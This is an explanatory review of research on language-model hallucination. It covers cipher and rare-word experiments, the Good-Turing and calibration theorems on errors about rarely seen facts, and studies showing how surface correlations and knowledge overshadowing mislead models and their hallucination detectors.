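| Share of pairs judged correctly | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 79.7% | 80.4% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
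| Common replacements | 72.5% | 73.8% | 72.7% | 75.3% |
| Rare replacements | 71.7% | 72.8% | 71.5% | 75.6% |
| Very rare replacements | 70.8% | 71.9% | 70.5% | 74.9% |

Replacing words, even with common ones, lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points, perhaps because the new sentences were often odd in meaning. Using very rare replacements instead of common ones lowered it by only another 0.4 to 2.2 points. Rare words made whole sentences much less probable, but the models' preference for the grammatical version hardly changed. Word frequency and the size of this preference were almost uncorrelated in all four models.

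This conflicts less with the cipher results than it may seem. Suppose a model gives a grammatical sentence with common words a probability of one in 10¹² and its ungrammatical partner one in 10¹³. With rare words, the probabilities might fall to one in 10¹⁸ and one in 10¹⁹. Both sentences are a million times less probable, but the grammatical one is still ten times more likely. In the "otters" example, by contrast, only the correct answer contains the rare word, so the word's low probability makes that answer less likely relative to the alternatives.

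Rare words therefore seem to do the most harm when they make the right answer less familiar than a wrong one. Rarity also mattered more for some kinds of grammar than others. Average accuracy on agreement between words such as "that" and "man" fell by 3.6 points from common to very rare words, while accuracy on one other construction rose by 2.8. White and Arase did not test the models on writing text or recalling facts, so their results provide little evidence about hallucination.

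### Working one letter at a time

Models do better at ciphers when they write out each step, but they can still be biased towards a likely final answer. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 on single seven-letter words encoded with each of the 25 shift ciphers. The words ranged from common ones such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 got nothing right for most shifts when it had to answer immediately, but its average accuracy rose to 32 per cent when it decoded one letter at a time.

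The researchers also gave GPT-4 an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, and it was almost always right. It could evidently do the arithmetic, so they looked for other causes of its errors with letters.

One factor was the number of places each letter had to move. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew from one to 12, then recovered at the largest shifts, because moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. We would expect this pattern from a model that follows the rule but sometimes makes mistakes. Accuracy jumped at 13, even though that shift requires the most counting. This suggests that familiarity with the cipher also helped.

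GPT-4 also did worse when the answer was a less probable word. With a shift of 13, it decoded 70 of the 100 most probable words but only 26 of the 100 least probable. Comparing its individual letters with its final answers showed where this difference arose.

| GPT-4 with a shift of 13 | Common words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| Every letter decoded correctly | 16 | 16 |
| Of these, final answer correct | 15 | 7 |
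| At least one letter wrong | 84 | 84 |
| Of these, final answer correct | 55 | 19 |
| Total correct answers | 70 | 26 |

In the table, GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly for 16 common words and 16 nonsense words, but then put the letters together incorrectly for one of the common words and nine of the nonsense words. The whole difference in accuracy therefore appeared when it put the letters together. Prabhakar and colleagues illustrate this with a model that works out the letters S, T, A and Z and then writes "STAY", which corrects a mistake if the message said "STAY" but introduces one if it said "STAZ".

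A user who reads the steps may therefore find nothing wrong with them, even though the conclusion is false. The 19 nonsense words that GPT-4 got right after a wrong step are harder to explain. The researchers suggest that it may have learned this cipher well enough to go directly from the coded word to the answer. With a shift of four, GPT-4 got only one nonsense word in 100 right after a wrong step.

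The steps helped only when GPT-4 wrote the letters down. When the researchers told it to work out each letter silently and print an asterisk instead, accuracy was about the same as without any steps. Gekhman and colleagues did find that repeating a meaningless phrase helped Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts, but that model had a built-in reasoning mode, and recalling a fact doesn't require keeping track of a string of letters.

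### Models trained to reason

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, ran some of the earlier tests on it. o1 decoded 92 per cent of the most probable sentences and 47 per cent of the least probable, compared with 51 and 13 per cent for GPT-4. It did much better on both, but the gap between them was, if anything, slightly wider than GPT-4's.

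At first, the model did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. It formed 99.9 per cent of second-letter acronyms correctly and 100 per cent of first-letter ones. But when scores are this close to perfect, a test can't show whether one task is harder than the other. The researchers made sorting more difficult by using lists in which every word began with "i", and the model did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. Similarly, it decoded messages shifted by 12 and 13 letters about equally well when they were likely sentences, but did worse with 12 when they were unlikely ones.

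OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported its length in tokens, which gives another measure of difficulty. In all four tasks where the researchers varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more tokens to decode rare ciphers and to form acronyms from second letters than it did for the common versions of those tasks, though its accuracy was nearly the same. Token use was similar for the common and rare versions of the other three tasks. Extra reasoning can therefore compensate for an unfamiliar task, but it takes more time and money.

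A model like o1 could favour likely text while writing its reasoning, as GPT-4 did when it assembled its letters. It could also consider several lines of reasoning and favour the one with the more plausible conclusion. McCoy and colleagues could not tell which of these happened in o1 because they could not read its reasoning.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025), a later study, found more direct signs of the second problem when it tested several models on English words and nonsense words in shift ciphers. When QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, decoded nonsense, it often wrote that its answer seemed wrong because the result was not English, and it ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. It got none of these messages right. DeepSeek-R1 wrote similar doubts on the one message the researchers tried, but eventually decoded it correctly. It then failed all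 five attempts to encode the same nonsense words.

They also tested GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model but listed the letters when it had room to. With a shift of three, it decoded all of the English messages and 28 per cent of the nonsense ones. With a shift of nine, it decoded 68 and 32 per cent. Both kinds of message look like gibberish in cipher, so the difference presumably comes from the answer. Musawi and Lu suggest that the model had memorised how common words look in cipher. That is plausible for a shift of three, which is common in web text, but less so for nine. A general preference for English words would explain the results at both shifts.

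The same model, GPT-4o, could avoid the problem by writing a program. Musawi and Lu asked it for both a program and an answer, then ran the programs themselves. Every program decoded its message correctly, whether or not the message was English, but many of the answers the model wrote alongside them were wrong.

Names are another kind of unlikely text. In *CipherBank* (2025), a set of decryption problems, names account for 38 per cent of the errors in one breakdown of rot-13 results, more than omissions, rearrangements or any other category. This fits the pattern, but we can't tell whether names were unusually hard without knowing how often they occurred in the messages.

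### The historical ciphers of 2026

By late 2026, models were solving problems far harder than these. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to solve a coded letter from 1809 in six hours. The letter gave Auguste de Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals, the locations of French and allied troops. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), Church gave the model one blurry scan from a 1969 journal, and it transcribed the symbols and broke the code.

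McCoy and colleagues gave models the key in their tests, but nobody gave it to this model, so its task was much more difficult. The task was also very rare, since few documents can have explained this particular code. The result shows that a current model can succeed at a rare task. But it is a single success, which people heard about because it was a success, and it doesn't show whether the model is still less accurate when the right answer is unlikely. To test that, researchers would have to encode likely and unlikely messages in the same cipher, give the model the same tools and time for each, and compare its accuracy over many attempts.

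The model's preference for likely text may even have helped. Codebreakers recognise a correct key partly because it turns symbols into sensible language, and a French military briefing is much more predictable than a scrambled sentence. The preference would hurt accuracy if the sender had written something odd, or if the model replaced an unfamiliar name with a common one.

The model also had a way to avoid such mistakes. DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026) describes how it wrote programs and compared its results with historical records. A program applies a key the same way whether the result is an ordinary phrase or an obscure surname, which is why McCoy and colleagues had expected models that could run code to do well on their tasks. Church published the transcription, the key and a program that reproduces the decryption, so other people can check the names and troop numbers.

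## Why does training on true text still produce errors about rare facts?

A base model may state a birthday even for someone who never appeared in its training text, because some of the text it has to predict will mention birthdays it has never seen. This leads to errors even if the training text is entirely true and the model remembers all of it. Counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many errors to expect.

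### Estimating what the training text left out

Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, drawn at random from everything written about birthdays. Of these, 200 are singletons, each giving a birthday that appears nowhere else in the text. The other 800 give the birthdays of 100 better-known people, eight times each. The missing mass is the probability that the next birthday statement drawn from the same source will state a fact not found in the first 1,000. Nobody can measure it directly, because it depends on text outside the sample.

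The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of singletons divided by the total number of statements, which here is 200 / 1,000, or 20 per cent. Alan Turing devised it, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper on species frequencies. The estimate works because a statement taken out of the sample does not appear among the other 999 only if it is one of the 200 singletons. A fifth of the statements are therefore new relative to the rest, and the next statement should be new about as often.

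The estimate divides the number of singletons by the number of statements rather than the number of people. Two thirds of the people in this example are singletons, but the missing mass is only about 20 per cent because most of the statements are about the better-known people.

With a sample this small, the estimate could be quite inaccurate. Kalai and colleagues give a formula for the worst-case error in the supplement to their 2026 paper. With 95 per cent probability, the missing mass is within 16 percentage points of the estimate for a sample of 1,000 statements, and within about half a point for a million. The formula assumes independent random draws, but developers usually remove duplicate documents from training text. This can turn a repeated fact into a singleton and make the estimate too high.

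### From missing facts to false ones

About a fifth of the birthday statements in new text will concern birthdays that the model has never read, so a base model that predicts text well should give such statements about a fifth of the probability it gives to all birthday statements. Training pushes the model towards this because the penalty for each statement is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A model that gave no probability to new birthdays would receive an infinite penalty as soon as one appeared. But the model has no information about which date is correct. If it chooses among 365 dates at random, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and about 19.9 per cent of all the birthday statements it generates will be false.

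Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this reasoning into a theorem about models that generate text without a prompt. In its simplest form, it holds with at least 99 per cent probability for any training method:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the hallucination rate is the share of generated documents that contain a falsehood. Miscalibration compares the model's probabilities with how often statements occur in real text. If we group statements that a calibrated model gives similar probabilities, each group has the same total probability under the model as in real text. The model can still be wrong about individual statements within a group, so it can spread its probability over thousands of unseen statements of which only a few are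 true.

For simplicity, the proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that everything in the training text is true, and that the documents are independent draws from a world that does not change. It also assumes that there are far more possible falsehoods than facts, and that the facts are arbitrary, so after training every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala's main example is a post about who ate what for lunch, where and when. If some people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn their habits and make fewer errors, so the theorem does not cover their lunches.

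The theorem assumes perfect training text, which favors the model, so it shows that errors in the text are not the only source of hallucination. The errors are unavoidable because the theorem also assumes that facts are arbitrary, so its relevance depends on how realistic that assumption is. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that hallucination might be less likely with real text than in their simplified version, for instance because real documents contain several related facts.

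The theorem also works poorly for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or about 82 percentage points, which cancels out almost any singleton rate. The theorem works better for lunches because the number of possible meals is enormous.

Kalai and Vempala also showed that no one could prove a much higher minimum hallucination rate. They described a model that memorises the training facts. With a probability equal to the singleton rate, it generates a random unseen statement, and otherwise it repeats a random training fact. This model is useless, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate.

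### Turning a generator into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that respond to prompts and can decline to answer. They showed that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any language model can be used as a classifier by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must generate many errors, unless the model is poorly calibrated.

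Suppose real text mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often, but a model's training text happened to include only 80 of them. Each person has 364 false birthdays, so there are 36,400 false statements in total, and 200 valid ones if we count an "I don't know" for each person as valid. The classifier is tested on statements drawn half from real text and half at random from the false ones. It accepts a statement if the model's probability for it is above 1/36,400, which is 1 divided by the number of false statements.

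A well-trained base model gives each of the 80 birthdays it has seen a probability of 1/100. It divides the remaining fifth evenly among the 7,300 possible dates for the other 20 people, so each date gets 1/36,500. That is just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects all 7,300, including the 20 true ones. It therefore misclassifies 20 per cent of the true statements and none of the false ones, for an overall misclassification rate of 10 per cent.

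Theorem 1 in the paper connects this rate to the errors that the model generates:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

err is the share of generated statements that are errors, and err_iiv is the misclassification rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. δ is a simple measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability of all statements above the threshold under the model and their total probability in real text.

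The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generated errors as to the misclassification rate. If the classifier rejects true statements, the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, or at most |V|/|E| in total. But a calibrated model must give as much total probability to statements below the threshold as real text does, so nearly all of that probability goes to errors.

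The table applies the theorem to the well-trained base model and to two models that avoid errors. One of these two outputs "I don't know" when asked about the 20 people whose birthdays are missing from the training data, and the other outputs only the 80 birthdays in the training data.

| | Guesses a date | Says "I don't know" | States only the 80 birthdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
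| Valid statements / false statements | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Miscalibration (δ) | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Minimum error rate from the theorem | 19.5% | None | None |
| Actual error rate | 19.9% | 0% | 0% |

The two models that make no errors have learned no more birthdays than the first model. They avoid errors by producing statements at different frequencies from real text, where a fifth of birthday statements are about the missing people and, in this example, nobody writes "I don't know".

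Pretraining should tend to remove such departures. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the training penalty changes as the probabilities of all the accepted statements rise or fall by the same factor. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment of this kind would reduce the penalty.

For arbitrary facts, the paper also gives a bound based on singletons. With at least 99 per cent probability over the facts and a training text of N examples:

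err ≥ singleton rate − 2/(fewest wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million examples, a perfectly calibrated model must make errors in at least 18.0 per cent of its responses. The paper also describes a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most 20.1 per cent in this case, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be. With only 1,000 examples, the third term is about 240 percentage points and the bound gives no minimum error rate, so the 20 per cent in the first example is an estimate.

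The proof relies on the training text containing no information about the missing answers. One can therefore imagine drawing them at random after training, when no training method can take them into account.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the bound. A base model learns how often writers say they don't know something, which depends on what the writers know rather than what the model has learned.

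The calibrated model in the paper remembers every singleton and makes errors only about facts it has never seen, so the singleton bound does not predict that models will get singletons wrong. Real models should do worse, since they often fail to store or recall facts they have seen a few times. The bound also assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training text, so people who mostly ask about obscure subjects should expect a higher error rate.

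### Birthdays, spelling and capital cities

Missing mass does not always lead to errors. Almost every long sentence in a training text appears there only once, so almost every long sentence written in the future will be new. Models still rarely misspell words in new sentences, because spelling follows patterns that also apply to unseen text. A classifier can learn to reject "Greatings" without having seen that mistake.

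Nobody could work out the capital of Australia from the country's name, but the training text mentions each capital many times, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the bound allows a model to get them all right. People's birthdays can't be worked out from their names either, and the text mentions most of them rarely. OpenAI compares learning birthdays to labelling photographs of pets with the animals' birthdays, a task at which any algorithm would fail, however advanced.

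Other errors come from the limits of the model itself. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The question contains all the information needed, so a better model can answer it correctly without more training text, but even a better model could not work out an unpublished birthday.

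A low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy, because the theorems give only a minimum error rate. References to books and articles are therefore harder for the theory to explain. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles should appear several times in the training text, and the singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store them less reliably than a database does.

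Many medical facts are partly arbitrary. A drug whose name ends in "-olol" is usually a beta blocker, so a model could correctly classify one it has never seen. The drug's starting dose in a rare disease is harder to infer, though doses of similar drugs might narrow the range. The theorems apply best to facts that have no such clues.

### Changing how often facts repeat

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often facts appeared in training. ("Monofact" is Kalai and Vempala's word for a singleton.) Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. Each fact listed a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They drew 10,000 statements for each training set, varying how much more often some facts repeated than others, and had each model generate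 10,000 statements.

The share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly, from about 0 to 50 per cent, as the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent. This slope of one half is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate. But the results do not isolate the effect of missing facts. A training set of fixed size with fewer singletons usually contains fewer different facts, so these models also had less to learn. Bigram models can also make errors by combining parts of different films, for example by following "Drama" with any year that followed it in the training data.

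Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four larger models on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. Models trained on fewer singletons learned faster and hallucinated less. The researchers then tried to reduce hallucination by making the models miscalibrated. They trained one model, T5-Small, on data with a singleton rate of about 28 per cent and repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times each in the last third of training. This reduced the share of false statements in freely generated text by about 40 per cent.

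Repetition reduced these errors, but once it began, T5-Small's accuracy on prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed about the same, while a normally trained model kept improving. Miao and Kearns think that repetition made the model more confident about the repeated facts, so it generated them more often and uncertain ones less often. That reduces errors when the prompt leaves open whom to write about, but it helps little when a user asks about someone whose facts were not repeated.

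The effect also depended on the type of model. Repetition late in training increased hallucination in two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer than T5's to that of most current chatbots. Early repetition reduced hallucination by 8 to 10 per cent in those models but made no difference in the T5 models. The study therefore provides weaker evidence for repeating 5 per cent of training data than for the broader claim that the pattern of repetition matters.

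### Going beyond the training text

The table of three models suggests that giving up calibration can eliminate errors, but it does not always do so, since a model that always gives the same wrong birthday is also poorly calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, looked for a simpler condition that leads to hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements not in its training text.

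If the training text is entirely true, a model can hallucinate only by producing statements outside it. Das and Srivastava proved that, under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that produces such unseen statements will very likely hallucinate. If it spreads its probability over many of them, most of that probability goes to false ones, because nearly all unseen statements are false. If it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for picking the true ones and will almost certainly favour false ones. When unseen statements outnumber facts by 10,000 to one, there is a 99 per cent probability that at least 99 per cent of the probability the model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones.

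Giving up calibration therefore reduces hallucination if it makes the model stay closer to statements it has seen, and otherwise may not help. The new bound also does not weaken as the training text grows, unlike one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds, which left open the possibility that enough text would eliminate hallucination. More text can still reduce hallucination by including previously unseen facts, which may lower the innovation rate.

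The result depends heavily on how the framework defines truth. In this framework, a statement is true only if it could appear in the source of the training text, and a model cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones. In practice, useful models often produce correct statements that were not in their training text. For example, a model can produce the correct statement that 17 is less than 124,398, even if nobody has written it down, because it has learned a rule.

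Das and Srivastava tested a less artificial case by training simple models on 2,350 customer reviews. Innovation closely tracked what they called hallucination, but their judges assessed only whether each generated text could be a review. An ungrammatical sentence could fail that test without making a false claim, so the experiment gives little evidence about factual errors.

Other theorists study the trade-off between the variety of a model's output and how often it errs. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some collections of languages (a language here is a set of valid strings), no algorithm can get below a certain hallucination rate, even by producing less varied output. The proof concerns an abstract problem of learning a language from examples, so it does not give a minimum rate for any existing chatbot.

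### Are hallucinations inevitable?

IIT Library's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* cites the 2025 version of Kalai and colleagues' paper and concludes that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and Vempala warned against that conclusion in the introduction to their earlier paper, and OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper rejects it because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

Most language models give every possible string some probability, so they will eventually produce a falsehood if they generate enough text. This result is trivial, because falsehoods could still be negligibly rare. The theorems are useful because they give a minimum rate of falsehoods, which applies only to models that are close to calibrated and to facts that nobody could infer from the training text.

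OpenAI's 2025 paper describes an easily built system that avoids the minimum error rate. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. The system never hallucinates if the database is correct, but it answers very few questions, so it doesn't show that a broadly useful assistant could avoid hallucination without becoming much less useful. Such an assistant would have to recognise which facts it has learned reliably, and the theorems don't establish how difficult that is.

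Kalai and colleagues write that models which have gone through later training "should be poorly calibrated". By calibration they mean matching the frequencies of the training text, so they are not recommending overconfidence. An assistant that says "I don't know" far more often than people do on the Internet is poorly calibrated in this sense, but the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence may still be right nine times out of ten.

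## Why do surface correlations fail on exceptions?

A language model can often guess a fact it has never read, because a surname, a profession or a turn of phrase offers a clue. Such clues make the model more accurate on average, but its remaining errors then fall mostly on exceptions, and it can be just as confident about those as it is when the clue is right. An assistant that declines to answer only when its confidence is low will therefore still make many of these errors.

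### A surname that is right nine times in ten

Suppose each surname is associated with one of 100 cities. Nine times in ten, a person comes from that city. Otherwise the surname is uninformative, and all 100 cities, including that one, are equally likely. The surname's city then has a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/100, or 90.1 per cent, and every other city has 0.1 per cent.

The table compares a model that ignores surnames with one that uses them, when both answer questions about people they have never read about. The training penalties use natural logarithms.

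| | Ignores surnames | Uses surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 1% | 90.1% |
| Confidence in each guess | 1% | 90.1% |
| Average training penalty | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Penalty when the surname misleads | 4.6 | 6.9 |

Training reduces the average penalty, so it favours using surnames even though this increases the penalty on exceptions. In 1,000 answers about new people, the model that uses surnames gets 901 right and 99 wrong, with the same confidence in each. No confidence threshold can separate the errors from the correct answers, because the model has the same evidence for both. A threshold of 90 per cent lets through every answer, including the 99 errors, while a threshold of 91 per cent withholds every answer, including the 901 correct ones.

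This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't identify the exceptions. The same would be true of a model that had learned the usual symptoms of a heart attack and was given a case without chest pain.

A high threshold could still separate people in the training data from those who aren't if the model always gave facts from that data a probability of 99 per cent, but a surname can also override a weak memory. Suppose a person's surname suggests the wrong city, and the model's weak memory of that person makes the right city 100 times as likely, relative to the others, as it would otherwise be. Without the surname, the right city would have a probability of about 50 per cent and would be the model's answer. With the surname, the right city has a probability of 9 per cent, and the wrong city has 82 per cent.

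### Twenty thousand invented people

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created this situation with profiles of 20,000 invented people. Each had a first name, middle name, surname and six attributes, such as birth city and employer. The researchers matched surnames to particular attributes and varied the strength of the link, ρ. A person's attribute matched their surname with probability ρ and was otherwise random.

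They trained models similar to GPT-2 on text describing 10,000 of these people in 50 ways each, and then on questions and answers about half of them. To test hallucination detectors, they took 2,000 people from the training text, invented others by changing the middle names, and asked the models for everyone's birthplace. The new names belonged to nobody, so any birthplace a model gave for them counted as a hallucination.

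The detectors had to distinguish these answers from answers about the original people. Three used the model's output probabilities: perplexity, entropy (how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens), and entropy within a short stretch of text. The fourth calculated a score from the model's attention, which passes information between words. The fifth was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations (the values it computes internally as it processes text).

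Some detectors worked well when ρ was zero, but their performance fell sharply as ρ increased, and most were unreliable at 0.9. The models also became more likely to give invented people the attribute that matched their surname. Wang and colleagues found the same decline when they continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, which had already been trained on ordinary text.

This test measures whether a detector can distinguish recall from guessing, which is not quite the same as distinguishing true answers from false ones. If the invented people had been real and had followed the same pattern, about 90 per cent of the surname guesses at ρ = 0.9 would have been right. The detectors' failure is therefore better evidence that correlations make missing knowledge hard to detect than that they do so for false statements.

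The researchers also tried refusal training, adding questions about unfamiliar people with the answer "I don't know". They tested the models on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people with similar distributions of names. As ρ increased, the models answered fewer questions about known people correctly and refused fewer questions about unknown people. Models with about 100 million to 1 billion parameters had the same problem, and larger ones were no more resistant.

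The models rarely gave false answers about people in their training text. Almost all of their lost accuracy came from refusing questions about these people. They also answered questions about people they had never seen. Both errors would be expected if the surname made the two groups look alike. Teaching a model to refuse questions about some attributes had little effect on its refusals about others.

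The wording of a question can have a similar effect. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues linked one attribute to a particular question template. Without this link, perplexity detected hallucinations almost perfectly, but its performance collapsed as the link grew stronger.

These experiments isolate the effect of correlation well, but they leave out much of what makes real text difficult. A real biography contains many clues, which may correct a misleading surname or reinforce it. Each known person also appeared in 50 descriptions, and the models trained on each description four times. The results therefore concern people who appeared often in training, and correlations might do more harm when a fact appears only once.

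### Real questions and shared Wikipedia articles

To look for the same effect in existing models, Wang and colleagues gave SimpleQA questions to GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. They could not set ρ here, so they estimated the strength of association from Wikipedia. For each question, they took a model's most common answer in ten attempts and extracted the names and other terms from the question and the answer. They then calculated

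overlap = articles mentioning both / articles mentioning either

For example, if one term appears in 1,000 articles, another in 500, and both together in 100, the overlap is 100/1,400, or about 0.07.

The questions fall into five groups by overlap. As overlap increased, models reported higher confidence and repeated the same answer more often. Detectors applied to the two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3, also performed worse. In the group with the highest overlap, most detectors did barely better than chance.

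In one question, the model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The table shows the overlap between each society and the terms in the question.

| Term in the question | Association for Computing Machinery (wrong) | American Academy of Arts and Sciences (right) |
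|---|---|---|
| "computer scientist" | 0.0785 | 0.0099 |
| "Sarita Vikram Adve" | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model relied on the general link between computer scientists and the association. That is plausible, but Adve's own name also overlaps more with the wrong answer than with the right one, so the model may instead have confused two societies connected with her.

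The example shows why overlap is a weak substitute for ρ. Like Kandpal and colleagues' document counts, overlap includes articles that don't state the relevant fact, and it doesn't separate misleading associations from correct ones. Higher confidence at higher overlap is not a fault in itself, since Paris and France share many articles and a model should be confident about that link. The detectors' decline is more worrying, but overlap may not be the cause, because the groups may also differ in topic or difficulty and the researchers did not vary overlap while keeping the question fixed.

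### Why generalising makes detection harder

Wang and colleagues use kernel regression, a simple form of machine learning, to explain the problem. It predicts a new point's label from the labels of similar training points, and its kernel determines how similarity affects the prediction. In their example, the points lie on a sphere and are labelled +1 or −1. The labels are 99 per cent +1 in one region, 99 per cent −1 in another, and random elsewhere.

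The sign of the model's output is its prediction, and the distance from zero is its confidence. In a region where 99 per cent of labels are +1 and the rest are −1, the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The researchers proved that, with enough data and under certain technical conditions, a model that generalises well gives outputs close to 0.98 for new points in that region, even if it has memorised every training example, including the exceptions. In the region with random labels, its outputs for new points approach zero.

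A detector that flags outputs with confidence below, for example, 0.5 will therefore catch guesses in the random region but miss those where the correlation is strong. An extremely narrow kernel avoids this by treating even nearby points as unrelated. The model then memorises its training examples and assigns almost no confidence to anything else, but it can no longer generalise.

The theorem applies to thresholds below 0.98. A higher threshold might separate new points from memorised ones, whose outputs are exactly +1 or −1, but it would also reject guesses that are right 99 per cent of the time. The theory extends to neural networks only through an approximation for extremely wide networks, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't establish how large it is in a chatbot.

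### Rare and common words in inference

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) studied whether models can tell when one statement implies another. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" implies "Whiskey contains alcohol", but not the reverse. Specific phrases tend to be rarer than general ones, so a model could often get the direction right by assuming that rarer phrases imply more common ones, even though frequency doesn't determine whether an implication holds.

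The researchers replaced the verb phrase in each first statement with a random one, so that it should no longer imply the second. They also replaced names with labels such as "location X" to stop the models from recalling facts. When the first phrase was rarer than the second, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to claim a false implication as when it was more common. Two of the three were base models, so pretraining alone can produce this bias. The frequencies came from Google's counts of phrases in books, which only roughly match the models' training text.

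Familiar names also caused errors. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3 per cent of true implications in the original sentences, but only 66.5 per cent when rare names of the same kind replaced the original ones, and 55.3 per cent when common names did. Models usually recall more facts about well-known subjects, but here familiarity seems to have made it harder to judge the sentence itself.

### Knowledge overshadowing

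A frequent association can also displace a rarer one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) called this knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. It happens when a prompt contains several conditions and the model answers as though one of them were missing. In the surname example, the surname overshadows the rest of the person's name.

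Researchers asked OLMo-7B, whose training text is public, for outstanding female AI scientists. Its answers included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The researchers counted 431 relevant mentions of men in the training text and none of women, so this error is hard to distinguish from ignorance. When asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model named Albert Einstein. In that case, affirmative mentions outnumbered negative ones by only 11,365 to 7,265.

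In a controlled test, the researchers trained existing models on invented facts, with 10 to 100 common examples for every rare one. They measured the relative hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave the common answer to a rare question, divided by how often it answered common questions correctly. If those figures were 40 and 80 per cent, the rate would be 50 per cent. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

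| Common examples for each rare one | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When an event happened | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Where an event happened | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| A person's gender | 57.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| Questions containing "not" | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Random sequences of tokens | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on random tokens and fitted a formula to the results:

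R = α log(P / P₀)

R is the relative hallucination rate, P is the ratio of common to rare examples, and α and P₀ are constants. Under the formula, each doubling of P adds the same number of percentage points to R. This can't continue indefinitely, since Llama-2-7B reached 100 per cent on random sequences at a ratio of 100.

The researchers found the same kind of relationship for model size and for relative length, which is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare case. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", "singer" is one of seven words, so the relative length is 7. A model that overlooks "singer" may answer "Kim Jong Un". When asked about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly said it had no chance of being alive if the question was short, but said 50 per cent if a longer description surrounded the word "dead".

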